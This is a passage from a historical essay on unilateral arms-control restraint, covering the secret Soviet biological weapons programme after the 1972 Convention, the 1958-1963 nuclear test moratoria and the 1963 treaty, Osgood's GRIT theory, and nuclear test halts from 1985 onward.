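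Meselson still thinks an unverified treaty is worth having, for a reason he learned from a Soviet diplomat. Governments usually decide in committee whether to pursue a biological weapons programme, and under a treaty someone from the foreign ministry can ask how exposure would affect other negotiations. The Soviet Union signed the Convention in 1972 and secretly enlarged its own programme, so either nobody in Moscow raised this concern or it was not enough to stop the expansion.

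## The Soviet biological weapons programme after the 1972 treaty

In the late 1960s many senior Soviet officers valued germ weapons about as little as their American counterparts did. The Soviet programme dated from 1928 and had turned nine agents, including smallpox and plague, into weapons. But Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who later worked for the programme, claimed that it had become so unproductive that the military command considered closing it. Around the time Nixon gave up biological weapons, the Soviet leadership decided to build a far larger programme, and it was carrying out that decision when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972.

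The standard history is Leitenberg and Zilinskas (2012), *The Soviet biological weapons program*. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, a later paper on why Moscow did the opposite of Washington, Zilinskas (2016) warns that the Soviet documents on the decision are still secret. Leitenberg and Zilinskas's account of the decision is partly inference because they relied heavily on interviews with former scientists, who knew a great deal about the laboratories but little about the leaders.

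### Two advocates

The idea of a new programme came largely from Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who wanted money for genetic engineering and, according to several former colleagues, had no personal interest in weapons. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. The armed forces were the surest source of funds. In the early 1970s Ovchinnikov became one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee.

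Vladimir Pasechnik, who later ran one of the programme's institutes, heard from friends that Ovchinnikov had sent the party leadership a memorandum in 1970 or early 1971, reportedly modelled on a physicist's 1938 appeal to Stalin for an atomic bomb. Ovchinnikov supposedly said that the party would never pay for ten new medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas is not sure the remark is genuine.

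Ovchinnikov's ally was General Yefim Smirnov, a doctor who had run the military's biological programme since the 1950s and had to defend it against officers who thought nuclear weapons made it pointless. Ovchinnikov gave him the new argument that the Americans would soon use genetic engineering to make deadlier germs.

Zilinskas thinks the Politburo left the decision to the General Staff, the armed forces' central planning body. Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, disliked thinking about military questions and had handed them to his defence minister. But once officials knew Brezhnev favoured biotechnology, they did what was needed without asking questions. Even the party's Defence Industry Department, which normally had a say in new weapons, was probably left out.

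Authority was concentrated, but the man at the top barely examined the question. Smirnov and Ovchinnikov needed to persuade only a few people. Zilinskas describes no meeting in Moscow like the one where Admiral Vannoy had to defend germ weapons before sceptical departments. Soviet scientists could not campaign against the weapons as Meselson had. The state was their only patron, which gave the most ambitious of them a reason to promote the weapons.

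### Biopreparat

Zilinskas dates the top-secret edict that created Biopreparat, the programme's civilian cover organisation, to 1971. The current director of Ovchinnikov's old institute dates the first government decree to 1973. If Zilinskas is right, the Soviet government had already decided to break the Convention while its diplomats were still negotiating it. Either way, most of the expansion came after the signing.

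Biopreparat looked like part of the civilian industry that made medicines and food supplements. It answered to the Defence Ministry's 15th Directorate, which Smirnov headed. Its projects included Ferment, the code name for work on weapons against people, and Ekology, which developed weapons against livestock and crops. The Defence Ministry kept its own institutes at Kirov, Sverdlovsk and Zagorsk, and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Five institutes of the Academy of Sciences also took part, as did organisations under the health and agriculture ministries.

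The new programme weaponised 15 agents, compared with the seven in the American arsenal that Nixon gave up. They included the Marburg virus, which has no effective treatment, and four animal diseases. Scientists also made plague bacteria that resisted common antibiotics. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes a project called Hunter, which aimed to combine a bacterium with a virus so that treating the bacterium with an antibiotic would release the virus. One Soviet bomblet closely resembled an American design declassified in the 1970s.

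Estimates of the workforce are less precise. A reviewer quoted on the bookseller Abbey's page for *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* puts it at as many as 65,000 people between 1928 and 1992. That figure includes both military and civilian staff and may be a peak or a total for all 64 years, so it should be read as an upper limit.

The best-known insider account is *Biohazard* (1999), the memoir of Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy chief from 1988 to 1992. He then moved to the United States, where he had a reputation to build, and the book's subtitle presents him as the man who ran the programme, though he was its second-in-command. Other defectors and documents support his general account of an enormous secret programme. His claim that it prepared to put anthrax on long-range missiles is more doubtful. Leitenberg and Zilinskas found no evidence of a biological warhead for such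 missiles, according to a summary from the Virtual Biosecurity Center, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. The delivery systems they found could not have reached the American mainland outside Alaska.

That finding also makes it less clear what the weapons were for. Former scientists, none of whom had seen a war plan, guessed that the General Staff meant to spread smallpox or plague among Americans who had survived a nuclear war, or to use germs against China's much larger population.

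Few people knew enough about the Soviet biological weapons programme to question it. It had a higher classification than the nuclear programme because the treaty was about to make it illegal, and only people with a special "F" clearance could know about it. Between 1990 and 1993 American researchers interviewed former senior Soviet planners about military strategy, and their two volumes of findings do not contain the word "biological". Zilinskas believes that even within the General Staff only a handful of officers knew. The secrecy meant that the weapons could not deter anyone, but the leadership evidently valued surprise more than deterrence. Zilinskas lists the high chance of keeping the programme secret among the reasons for going ahead.

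### Why Moscow doubted Nixon

Nixon's renunciation might have helped the Soviet officers who wanted to close their own programme, because it suggested that the Americans had also found germ weapons useless. Smirnov's side could answer that the renunciation was a hoax, and that the Pentagon had closed its laboratories but moved the work to universities and private companies.

The Americans had let the press watch them destroy their biological weapons stocks. In August 1972 they also let the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, tour buildings that were about to become cancer laboratories. He complained that the visit had been superficial. All the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had had to attend briefings where the KGB, the security service, told them that the American weapons work continued and the Soviet Union had to match it. Some of them thought this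 was a crude appeal to patriotism.

Senior intelligence officers probably knew better, but Soviet military intelligence routinely exaggerated American strength to get money for weapons, and few generals could check its claims. Some American publications added to the false impression, including a 1970 issue of a US Army journal that led with an article on "ethnic weapons", germs or poisons that would harm only some races. In the Soviet Union such an article would normally have had official approval, and Zilinskas thinks Soviet officers assumed this one did too.

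According to *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas suggest that US intelligence spread false stories that the United States was secretly continuing its own programme, and that these stories may have led to the huge Soviet expansion of anthrax production. If so, US intelligence was undermining the president's most visible act of restraint.

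It is impossible to tell how many Soviet officials sincerely believed in the hoax. The government had long been inventing such charges, and Leitenberg's testimony to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), dates its first false accusations of American germ warfare to 1949. A belief that protects budgets tends to survive whether or not people hold it sincerely, and nobody in Moscow outside the programme had both the information and the freedom to challenge this one.

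### Sverdlovsk, 1979

In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military production plant in Sverdlovsk, and the wind carried them over several districts of the city and six villages beyond it. At least 68 people died, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. Soviet officials blamed natural causes such as tainted meat, and kept to that explanation through a decade of American accusations.

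Unlike the Dugway accident, this one led to no limits on the weapons. The government moved production to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, where a new plant could make tons of anthrax if Moscow gave the order. Soviet newspapers could not investigate the deaths, and there was no elected opposition to hold hearings, so the leadership faced no political consequences at home for continuing.

### The defector and the president

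Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989, in late October by most accounts, and described a programme far larger than Western governments had suspected. The Kremlin's response is unusually well documented because Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee official, kept the papers. Hoffman (2010) published translations of them in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*.

On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry circulated a draft resolution that proposed telling the West that the Sverdlovsk accident was under investigation and exchanging some information with the Americans. Five days later Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, objected that there had been no accident at the military compound and that an exchange would contradict all the Soviet Union's statements that it had never had biological weapons. The next day a deputy foreign minister withdrew the passage as "unfortunate ambiguous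 wording". Two Central Committee officials complained that he had no right to disclose anything on the subject. Meselson's Soviet diplomat had hoped that a treaty would let foreign ministries speak up in such debates. The Soviet ministry did so some fifteen years after the treaty came into force, but it gave way within a week.

The British and American ambassadors delivered a formal protest on 14 May. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet president, asked for an explanation, and the next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry, sent him a letter. Hoffman calls Zaikov's history of the programme very selective, and concludes that officials were lying to their own president as well as to the world. Gorbachev must have known something about the programme, because the Politburo had been discussing it under the name "Special Problems" since November 1986, but it is unclear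 how much he knew before Zaikov's letter.

That summer the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons. He was reading from talking points that officials had drafted in Zaikov's office. British and American experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious. Leitenberg and Zilinskas believe Gorbachev did try to end the programme, but the British and American governments never obtained clear evidence that he succeeded.

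### Yeltsin's decree

In the spring of 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme in breach of the treaty. On 11 April he ordered an end to offensive research, the dismantling of experimental production lines and the closure of test sites. In September Russia promised to let British and American inspectors into its facilities.

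Yeltsin's decree was "not obeyed", according to a passage by Leitenberg and Zilinskas quoted in the online article *Soviet biological weapons program*. Zilinskas blames the Defence Ministry, which kept its institutes running and their work secret. The promised access to the institutes was never granted.

Yeltsin's order, like Nixon's, was one man's decision to end a whole class of weapon, and it relied on the military to carry it out. But the American services had hardly wanted their weapons, whereas the Russian ministry had spent two decades building its programme and hiding it. Nixon's order also had outside checks, including the press and the Senate committee that exposed the CIA's hidden toxin. Yeltsin relied on information from the ministry whose programme he was trying to stop. He also governed a state that had just collapsed and was short of money, so secrecy alone doesn't explain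 his failure.

After Vladimir Putin became acting president in 1999, Russia went back on the admission and again claimed that the Soviet programme had been purely defensive. It has also made disclosing information about the programme a crime.

### What governments say now

In its April 2025 compliance report, the US State Department (2025) assessed that Russia "maintains an offensive biological warfare program" and that it had absorbed the Soviet programme rather than dismantling it. The department cited costly renovations, which continued in 2024, at the former virus weapons institute in Zagorsk, now Sergiyev Posad. It also noted that Russia has never mentioned its military sites in its yearly declarations under the Convention. Neither point proves that Russia is making weapons, since a secretive defensive programme would look much the same, and any stronger evidence the government has is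 not public. The department made much the same charge in 2005, under a different administration (Arms Control Today, 2005).

In a 2025 statement to the United Nations, Russia claimed to have implemented the Biological Weapons Convention in full and accused the Pentagon of supporting a military biological programme in Ukraine. A Russian deputy foreign minister repeated the complaint in September 2026, according to Kommersant's *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий*. The UN had said in March 2022 that it had no data showing such violations.

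The secrecy makes even ordinary accidents hard to interpret. On 2 October 2026 a 28-year-old worker at a plague research institute in Siberia died of pneumonia. Russian officials said tests had found none of the germs she worked with, but more than 200 of her contacts went into quarantine without a public explanation, as Callaway reported in *Death in Siberia lab sparks plague fears, but Russia says no epidemic risk*. Nothing so far connects her death to weapons work.

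Nixon's renunciation still had value despite the Soviet breach. Tucker, in Issues in Science and Technology, calls the violation egregious but thinks it likely that many more states would have sought germ weapons if the United States had kept its own, though nobody can test that directly. In 2025 the State Department judged that only Russia and North Korea had offensive programmes, and raised lesser concerns about China and Iran. In all four countries, as in the Soviet Union, a small leadership can keep such work from its own public. All four are also adversaries of the United States, so the pattern may partly reflect where American intelligence looks hardest.

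## The first nuclear test moratorium, 1958–1963

No government could hide a large nuclear explosion in the open air, because the debris drifted around the world and other countries' instruments detected it. A leader who stopped testing could therefore soon see whether a rival had stopped too. Germ weapons were easier to hide, and the Soviet Union concealed its own for nearly two decades after signing a treaty against them. Between 1958 and 1963, Nikita Khrushchev, Dwight Eisenhower and John F. Kennedy each announced a halt to testing. Khrushchev's lasted six months. Eisenhower's, which the Soviet Union joined, lasted almost three years. Kennedy's led within two months to a treaty that is still in force.

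### Why states test, and why people objected

States explode nuclear weapons to find out whether a new design works, whether stored weapons still work, and what the blast does to ships, buildings and living things. Some tests check that a bomb will not produce a nuclear explosion if an accident ignites its conventional explosives. In the late 1950s American designers especially wanted small warheads for submarine missiles and missile interceptors. They measured a weapon's explosive energy, or yield, in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT) and megatons (millions of tons).

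A nuclear explosion in the air scatters radioactive dust, known as fallout. In 1954 an American test of 15 megatons in the Pacific spread fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died that year. Testing then became more frequent. *Battlefield of the Cold War* (Fehner and Gosling, 2006), a history for the US Department of Energy, cites a count of 19 tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain in 1956 and 42 in 1957.

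In October 1957 a panel of medical advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that built and tested American bombs, said publicly that fallout must do some harm. It expected a small increase in leukaemia deaths, and genetic damage that could over time be "large in absolute terms". By then governments in Asia and Europe were calling for an end to testing.

### Khrushchev moves first

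A halt to testing was already part of the Western negotiating position in August 1957, when the United States offered to suspend tests for up to two years as part of a wider disarmament agreement (Eisenhower, 1957, *Statement by the President After Authorizing Inclusion of Nuclear Test Suspension*). The talks broke up a few weeks later.

In March 1958 American intelligence expected Khrushchev to announce a halt to testing within days. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, wanted Eisenhower to act first by declaring that the United States would stop testing for two years after its next series. He noted that the government could decide this itself, without its allies' agreement. As Dulles recorded in *Memorandum of Conversation with the President*, three men strongly opposed him: Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the AEC; Donald Quarles, the deputy defence secretary; and General Nathan Twining,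 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Twining thought the allies might conclude that the Americans were frightened. Eisenhower asked whether he could present the decision as a routine administrative matter, but that raised difficulties too, and he let his advisers talk him out of a step he had the authority to take.

On 31 March the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping all tests and asked the United States and Britain to do the same. It had just finished a large series, so it lost little from the halt for some months. The United States was about to begin its own series, code-named Hardtack, after more than a year of planning. Khrushchev, who had become premier days before the announcement, repeated the appeal in a letter to Eisenhower on 4 April. The reply, quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, described the Soviet tests just completed as "of unprecedented intensity"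 and offered joint technical studies of how to police a ban.

The Soviet legislature formally decreed the halt, but Khrushchev and a few colleagues made the decision, and no wider body in Moscow was likely to refuse a step that gave up so little. Neither rival stopped testing in response, but the announcement gave Dulles his best argument in Washington, and within five months Eisenhower made his own offer. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 30 September 1958, blaming continued Western tests. The physicist Andrei Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb programme, had flown to Yalta but failed to talk Khrushchev out of resuming.

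### Eisenhower's divided advisers

Eisenhower had wavered for a year. In June 1957 Ernest Lawrence and Edward Teller, the founders of the Livermore weapons laboratory, told him that a test ban could be a "crime against humanity", because it would stop them from perfecting "clean" bombs that made less fallout. He answered that world opinion might crucify the United States "on a cross of atoms". The next day he complained to Dulles that he had heard so many views he was confused.

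The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. To reassure the public, Eisenhower brought in James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to head a new science advisory committee. The committee gave scientists from outside the weapons laboratories regular access to the president on testing for the first time. In April 1958 they advised him to stop testing after the Hardtack series, and Eisenhower told Killian that Teller and Lawrence had never completely convinced him that tests needed to continue.

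The scientists argued that the United States would finish Hardtack with better warheads than the Soviet Union across a wide range of sizes, and that further testing would let the Soviet Union catch up. More tests would improve American weapons too, but the Soviet Union had more to learn from each one. A paper from Killian's office, forwarded in *Memorandum From Keeny to Goodpaster*, argued that the American lead would have been even larger if both sides had stopped testing earlier.

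Strauss and Quarles replied that the two countries had different needs. The Soviet Union already had proven offensive warheads of up to four megatons, while the United States still lacked defensive warheads, which it would have to explode over its own cities and those of its allies. Strauss also called fallout a false issue, arguing that the danger to humanity lay in nuclear war. Killian thought the case for five more years of testing was weak if it would bring only marginal improvements. His committee also replied that the unsolved problems in missile defence were mostly electronic.

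Dulles put keeping allies ahead of improving nuclear weapons. At a meeting in April, according to a record that Dulles (1958) enclosed in *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Eisenhower*, he asked whether refining weapons was worth the country's moral isolation and warned that the United States might lose Japan, Germany and Britain within a few years. By August he was arguing that being "isolated, encircled and strangled" was a greater threat than atomic attack, as long as the United States could retaliate.

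The AEC looked for something short of a halt. Teller and AEC commissioner William Libby proposed that each superpower either limit its fallout to the equivalent of one megaton of fission a year or test only underground. Herter gave Killian the State Department's reply in *Letter From Acting Secretary of State Herter to the President’s Special Assistant*. He wrote that the Soviet Union would reject the proposal, keep exploiting the issue, and escape the inspections it had largely committed itself to accepting. He also argued that a cap would not discourage other countries from building bombs. The underground-only option was close to the treaty that the superpowers signed five years later.

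### What the experts thought they could detect

Scientists from both sides met in Geneva from 1 July 1958 to work out how to monitor a ban. Explosions in the air were fairly easy to monitor, but underground ones were harder because a small explosion resembles an earthquake on a distant seismometer. The Americans first proposed about 650 monitoring stations, which they thought could identify underground explosions down to one kiloton. The conference settled on about 170 stations on land and perhaps ten ships, which would identify most explosions of five kilotons or more.

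This rested on very little evidence. At an early August meeting, recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, John McCone, who had replaced Strauss at the AEC, pointed out that everyone was relying on a single underground test of 1.7 kilotons. Quarles wanted to exempt explosions too small to detect because he assumed the Soviet Union would carry them out anyway. Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA and the secretary's brother, did not expect the Soviet Union to test secretly if it ran a substantial risk of being caught. He thought it would either comply or find an excuse to denounce the agreement.

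*Note From Gray to Goodpaster* reports a conversation that October in which Teller was more pessimistic. He thought a suitable structure around a bomb could muffle its shock. Inspectors could prove that a tremor had been a nuclear test only by drilling down to the radioactivity, and he put the odds that any one hole would succeed at about one in 40,000. He was right that the Geneva plan was too optimistic. Data from that autumn's tests soon persuaded American officials that they needed a better system, and their attempt to reopen the technical questions did not help the negotiations.

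### The offer and the rush to test

Eisenhower admitted to Teller and McCone on 12 August that he favoured continued underground testing, but said that world opinion obliged the United States to follow another course. Strauss made a last appeal eight days later. He called the president's planned statement a surrender to the views of Adlai Stevenson, the Democrat Eisenhower had twice beaten for the presidency, and Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's own former disarmament adviser. Eisenhower answered that the AEC's alternatives led only to an indefinite arms race.

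On 22 August 1958, Eisenhower announced that the United States would stop nuclear testing for one year from the start of treaty negotiations on 31 October, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. The halt could continue if the powers set up working inspections and made progress on other arms control. Congress had no vote on the decision. According to Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, Eisenhower thought it best to have the two Democratic leaders in Congress call together the appropriate members of each house so he could notify them.

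Eisenhower had also made the halt easier for the AEC to accept. In July, Greene (1958) noted in *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles*, the president was inclined to tell the AEC to add any tests it really needed to Hardtack, since a political decision was coming. The series grew to 35 explosions. After the August announcement, the AEC carried out another 37 in Nevada in about seven weeks, including four on each of two days. Fallout reached Los Angeles in the last week of October, and the mayor telephoned the AEC to protest. The last bomb hung from a balloon all day on 31 October while the testers waited for safer weather, and at midnight they cancelled the test.

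The United States carried out a record 77 tests in 1958. The announcement of a stop brought many of them forward, so a comparison that starts on the first day of the moratorium overstates its effect. The Soviet Union also hurried, and it tested after the deadline, on 1 and 3 November. Eisenhower (1958) complained in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* but did not resume testing.

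### Almost three years without a test

For the next 34 months none of the three powers exploded a nuclear weapon. (France, which had made no promise, tested its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960.) Some American weapons scientists did not mind at first, because they were exhausted and had enough data to keep busy for a year or two. The AEC kept digging tunnels in Nevada so that it could resume testing within 90 days.

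The moratorium began with a weapon safety problem unresolved. The 1958 safety tests suggested that four types of American weapon might produce a nuclear yield if an accident set off their explosives at a single point. Los Alamos proposed experiments with so little nuclear material that they would produce almost no yield. Eisenhower ruled that these were not nuclear weapon tests, and the laboratory carried out 35 of them, starting in early 1960. Most released less energy than a thousandth of a pound of high explosive. His ruling was reasonable, but it shows that a leader who declares a moratorium alone also decides what counts as breaking it.

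The negotiations went badly. The Soviets demanded a veto over inspections, and Khrushchev called the inspections a cover for military espionage. In the spring of 1959 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, asked Eisenhower whether they might begin with a ban on atmospheric tests alone. American officials told him, according to another State Department memorandum, that this would need only a few control posts and some aircraft flights, with no mobile inspection teams. Khrushchev rejected this partial ban that year.

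When the one-year promise ran out, Eisenhower extended it to the end of 1959. The Soviet Union then said it would not resume testing until another country did. Time pointed out that this left the Americans to choose between letting the halt continue and taking the propaganda loss of testing first. On 29 December Eisenhower announced that the United States was free to resume testing but would not do so without notice. From New Year's Day 1960 the American halt had no legal or declared end date, but it lasted another 20 months. General Alfred Gruenther, one of Dulles's outside advisers, had warned in April 1958 that it would be hard to start again after stopping.

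### The end of the moratorium

Kennedy, who became president in January 1961, came under pressure from the AEC and the military to resume testing. He allowed only preliminary planning that June. Sakharov recalled that Khrushchev told a meeting of Soviet weapons scientists in July that tests would restart in the autumn. Sakharov passed him a note saying that this would mainly help the Americans, and Khrushchev answered at lunch, in front of everyone, that scientists should leave politics to politicians.

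On 30 August the Soviet Union announced its decision to resume testing, and two days later it exploded a bomb of about 150 kilotons. It carried out 50 atmospheric tests in 60 days, including one of 50 megatons, the largest man-made explosion ever. According to Fehner and Gosling, the tests' combined yield exceeded that of all previous test series by all countries. Such a series takes more than a few weeks to prepare, so Soviet officials had been getting ready while their diplomats negotiated. But Allen Dulles's forecast had been good, since there is no firm evidence of significant Soviet cheating during the moratorium, and Khrushchev ended it openly.

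Kennedy announced on 5 September 1961 that the United States would resume testing in laboratories and underground, "with no fallout". The first American test came ten days later and vented radioactive gas that drifted off the site. In 1962 the United States also set off 36 explosions in and over the Pacific. By the usual count, the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests that year, more than in any year before or since.

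Eisenhower had made the 1958 decision after a long interagency argument, and his authority mattered more in that decision than Nixon's did in the 1969 renunciation of germ weapons. The AEC would have vetoed the halt if it could. In August the Pentagon accepted a halt in principle, but only on conditions, and it wanted to continue tests too small to detect. That October General Andrew Goodpaster, the president's staff secretary, summed up the halt as a net loss and risk to American security, weighed against some relief from Soviet propaganda and a hope of further agreements.

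Congress might well have refused a halt too. Teller and Lawrence's testimony in 1957 had so shocked its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that the committee sent them to the president, and a treaty would have needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. Britain and the Soviet Union joined Eisenhower's halt, but France did not. The halt outlasted both its declared term and his presidency, and ended because the Soviet Union resumed testing. The case is evidence that a decision that is easy to make can be hard to reverse, at least for Eisenhower and Kennedy, who had to answer to critics at home and allies abroad. Khrushchev could resume testing with much less trouble.

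### Kennedy's speech and the treaty

On 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University in Washington, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. He said the declaration was no substitute for a treaty, and that American, British and Soviet negotiators would soon meet in Moscow to seek one. Eisenhower's offer had followed months of argument, but Kennedy prepared his speech with a few White House aides, and the departments saw it only late.

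The negotiators met on 15 July and agreed on a text in ten days. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the three governments signed on 5 August, bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It permits underground tests whose debris stays within the country's borders. Each side could check the ban with its own instruments, so the negotiators avoided the dispute over inspectors that had blocked agreement since 1958. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19.

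The 1963 test ban treaty codified a promise Kennedy made that June, which was narrower than the 1958 moratorium. The moratorium had covered underground tests as well as those above ground, and it collapsed almost two years before the treaty. The most intensive testing in history came in between. In his essay warning that a temporary AI pause could become indefinite, Barnett makes a common simplification when he lists the 1958 moratorium among those that governments later wrote into law.

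Testing continued after the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. The United States averaged 19 tests a year in the 1950s and 43 a year in the 1960s, counting the surge of 1962. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980, respectively. The treaty ended most of the fallout that had alarmed the public, but it did little to slow weapons development.

### Was 1963 a test of unilateral steps?

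Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, had published a theory that seemed to fit these events before they happened. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) he argued that two hostile states misread each other's offers, because each assumes that the other is looking for an advantage. Negotiations then stall, since neither will move without a guarantee. Osgood thought that one side could break this pattern by acting first, in a series of small steps, under a few rules:

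- It announces each step in advance, as part of a declared policy of reducing tension, and carries it out on schedule.
- It invites the rival to reciprocate, without making the step depend on a promise to do so.
- It chooses steps that the rival can check, and none that would weaken its ability to retaliate.
- It continues for a while even without an answer, takes larger steps if the rival responds, and resists firmly if the rival exploits them.

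Osgood called this graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT. In Grace's arms race game, it is a way to change what each player expects the other to do. It can work only if each player would rather hold back when the other does. If the rival prefers to build whatever happens, small steps only reveal this, though the side taking them gives up little.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni interpreted the summer of 1963 as a partial trial of such ideas in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967). Soviet newspapers printed Kennedy's speech in full. Khrushchev welcomed it and said he would stop producing strategic bombers. The Soviet Union dropped its objection to sending United Nations observers to Yemen, and the United States stopped opposing full status for Hungary's delegation at the UN. On 20 June, the two governments agreed to set up a direct communications link, the "hot line". The treaty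 followed in August, and an American sale of wheat to the Soviet Union in October. Etzioni concluded that gestures had reduced tension and made agreements easier, but acknowledged that the steps required little sacrifice. The United States had plenty of data from its 1962 tests, and the Soviet bombers were probably due to be retired anyway.

The sequence lends Osgood's theory some support, but other causes were at work. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had brought both leaders close to nuclear war, and they had been writing to each other about a test ban since that winter. Khrushchev was also quarrelling openly with China, which gave him a reason to settle with Washington. The Moscow talks cannot have been his answer to the speech, because Kennedy used the speech to announce them. An atmospheric ban had been under discussion since 1959, and the United States and Britain had offered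 one again in 1962. Underground testing continued, so each side gave up only the tests it could most easily do without. One episode with so many possible causes cannot confirm the theory. At most it shows that a unilateral step did no harm and probably sped up a deal that was already within reach.

The earlier halts help to separate some of these causes. Khrushchev gave up as little in March 1958 as Kennedy did in June 1963, so how much each leader gave up does not explain why only Kennedy got a quick response. Test schedules may explain part of the difference. In 1958 the Soviet Union had just finished a series and the United States was about to start one, while in June 1963 neither side had tested in the atmosphere for about five months. Eisenhower's deadline had worked in a similar way, by giving both sides time to finish the tests they most wanted. Verification also differed. Kennedy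 promised to stop only tests that the Soviet Union could detect from outside, whereas the 1958 halt included small underground tests, which the Geneva experts had found no reliable way to detect.

Kennedy made the June promise without needing anyone's approval. The treaty needed 67 votes in a full Senate and received 80. The Joint Chiefs backed it on condition that the government kept up a vigorous programme of underground tests, maintained its laboratories and stayed ready to resume testing in the atmosphere. The Senate would probably have rejected the ban on all testing that Kennedy had said he wanted. Britain and the Soviet Union matched his restraint, and none of the three countries has tested a weapon in the atmosphere since. His successors could leave the treaty on three months' notice if they decided that extraordinary events had endangered the country's supreme interests.

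## Nuclear test moratoria from 1985 to 2026

The 1963 treaty left underground testing legal, and over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than a thousand underground explosions. By the summer of 1996 the five oldest nuclear states had all stopped. The leaders of the Soviet Union, France and China ordered their countries' halts, although protesters in Kazakhstan had already made Soviet testing there very difficult. In the United States, Congress imposed the halt over the president's objections.

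| Halt | Who imposed it | What rivals did | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, August 1985 | Mikhail Gorbachev | The United States kept testing | Almost 19 months |
| Soviet Union, then Russia, from October 1990 | Gorbachev and Boris Yeltsin, after protests in Kazakhstan | France and the United States stopped in 1992 | Still in force |
| France, April 1992 | François Mitterrand | The United States stopped that autumn; China kept testing | Three years and five months |
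| United States, October 1992 | Congress | China kept testing until 1996 | Still in force |
| France, January 1996 | Jacques Chirac | China stopped six months later | Still in force, now under a treaty France has ratified |
| China, July 1996 | The party leadership | India and Pakistan tested in 1998 | In force by China's account; the United States alleges a secret test in 2020 |

### Gorbachev stops and Reagan does not

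At the end of July 1985, less than five months after becoming Soviet leader, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt would last until the end of the year, or longer if the United States joined it.

President Ronald Reagan refused to join the Soviet Union's 1985 test moratorium. His officials said that the Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of tests, that nobody could reliably detect small explosions, and that the United States would need to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons to deter attack.

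Gorbachev extended the Soviet testing halt several times, including in May 1986, less than three weeks after the Chernobyl reactor exploded, even though the United States tested more than 20 times during the halt. Soviet officials had called foreign inspectors spies since the 1950s, but that July Gorbachev let American scientists working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private environmental group, set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site to help detect tests. Reagan still did not join the halt, so the difficulty of detecting Soviet tests was probably not his main objection. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987, after the first American test of that year.

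Gorbachev's moratorium was a better trial of Osgood's theory than the summer of 1963, because he announced it in advance, made it easy to check, and kept it up for a year and a half even though the United States did not stop testing. In the terms of Grace's game, Reagan's government preferred to test whatever the Soviet Union did, so Soviet restraint could not change its choice. The two governments did open talks on testing in November 1987, and in 1988 their scientists measured explosions at each other's sites.

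Some members of Congress were willing to match Gorbachev's moratorium. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted 234 to 155 to cut off money for all but the smallest tests for a year, on condition that the Soviet Union did not test either. House leaders dropped the measure in October, just before Reagan met Gorbachev in Reykjavik. The Senate had a Republican majority and Reagan had a veto, so the House alone could not have stopped the tests. Reagan had the authority to order a halt himself, but he opposed the reciprocal restraint that the House, a more dispersed body, favoured.

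### The protests at Semipalatinsk

The Soviet Union carried out 456 nuclear tests at Semipalatinsk, in north-eastern Kazakhstan. People who lived nearby could not object in public until Gorbachev loosened censorship. In February 1989 radioactive gas escaped from underground tests at the site. Olzhas Suleimenov, a Kazakh poet who was running for the new Soviet parliament, was due to read his verse on television later that month, but read out an appeal against testing instead. Within days several thousand people gathered in Alma-Ata, the republic's capital, and founded a movement called Nevada–Semipalatinsk, after the American and Soviet test sites. It collected more than a million signatures, and coal miners in Karaganda threatened to strike.

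The Soviet authorities planned 18 nuclear tests for 1989 but cancelled 11. The last test at Semipalatinsk took place that October. According to Comănescu's *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (2026), the military then set off eight charges with a combined yield of 70 kilotons at its Arctic site on Novaya Zemlya on 24 October 1990. This was the last Soviet nuclear test.

Nursultan Nazarbayev, Kazakhstan's president, signed the decree that closed Semipalatinsk on 29 August 1991, a week after a coup against Gorbachev had failed. In October Gorbachev answered a round of American nuclear cuts with, among other things, a one-year halt to all tests, which Yeltsin later extended for Russia. (The Russian Foreign Ministry counts the moratorium from 1990, according to Moskva 24, a city news channel.)

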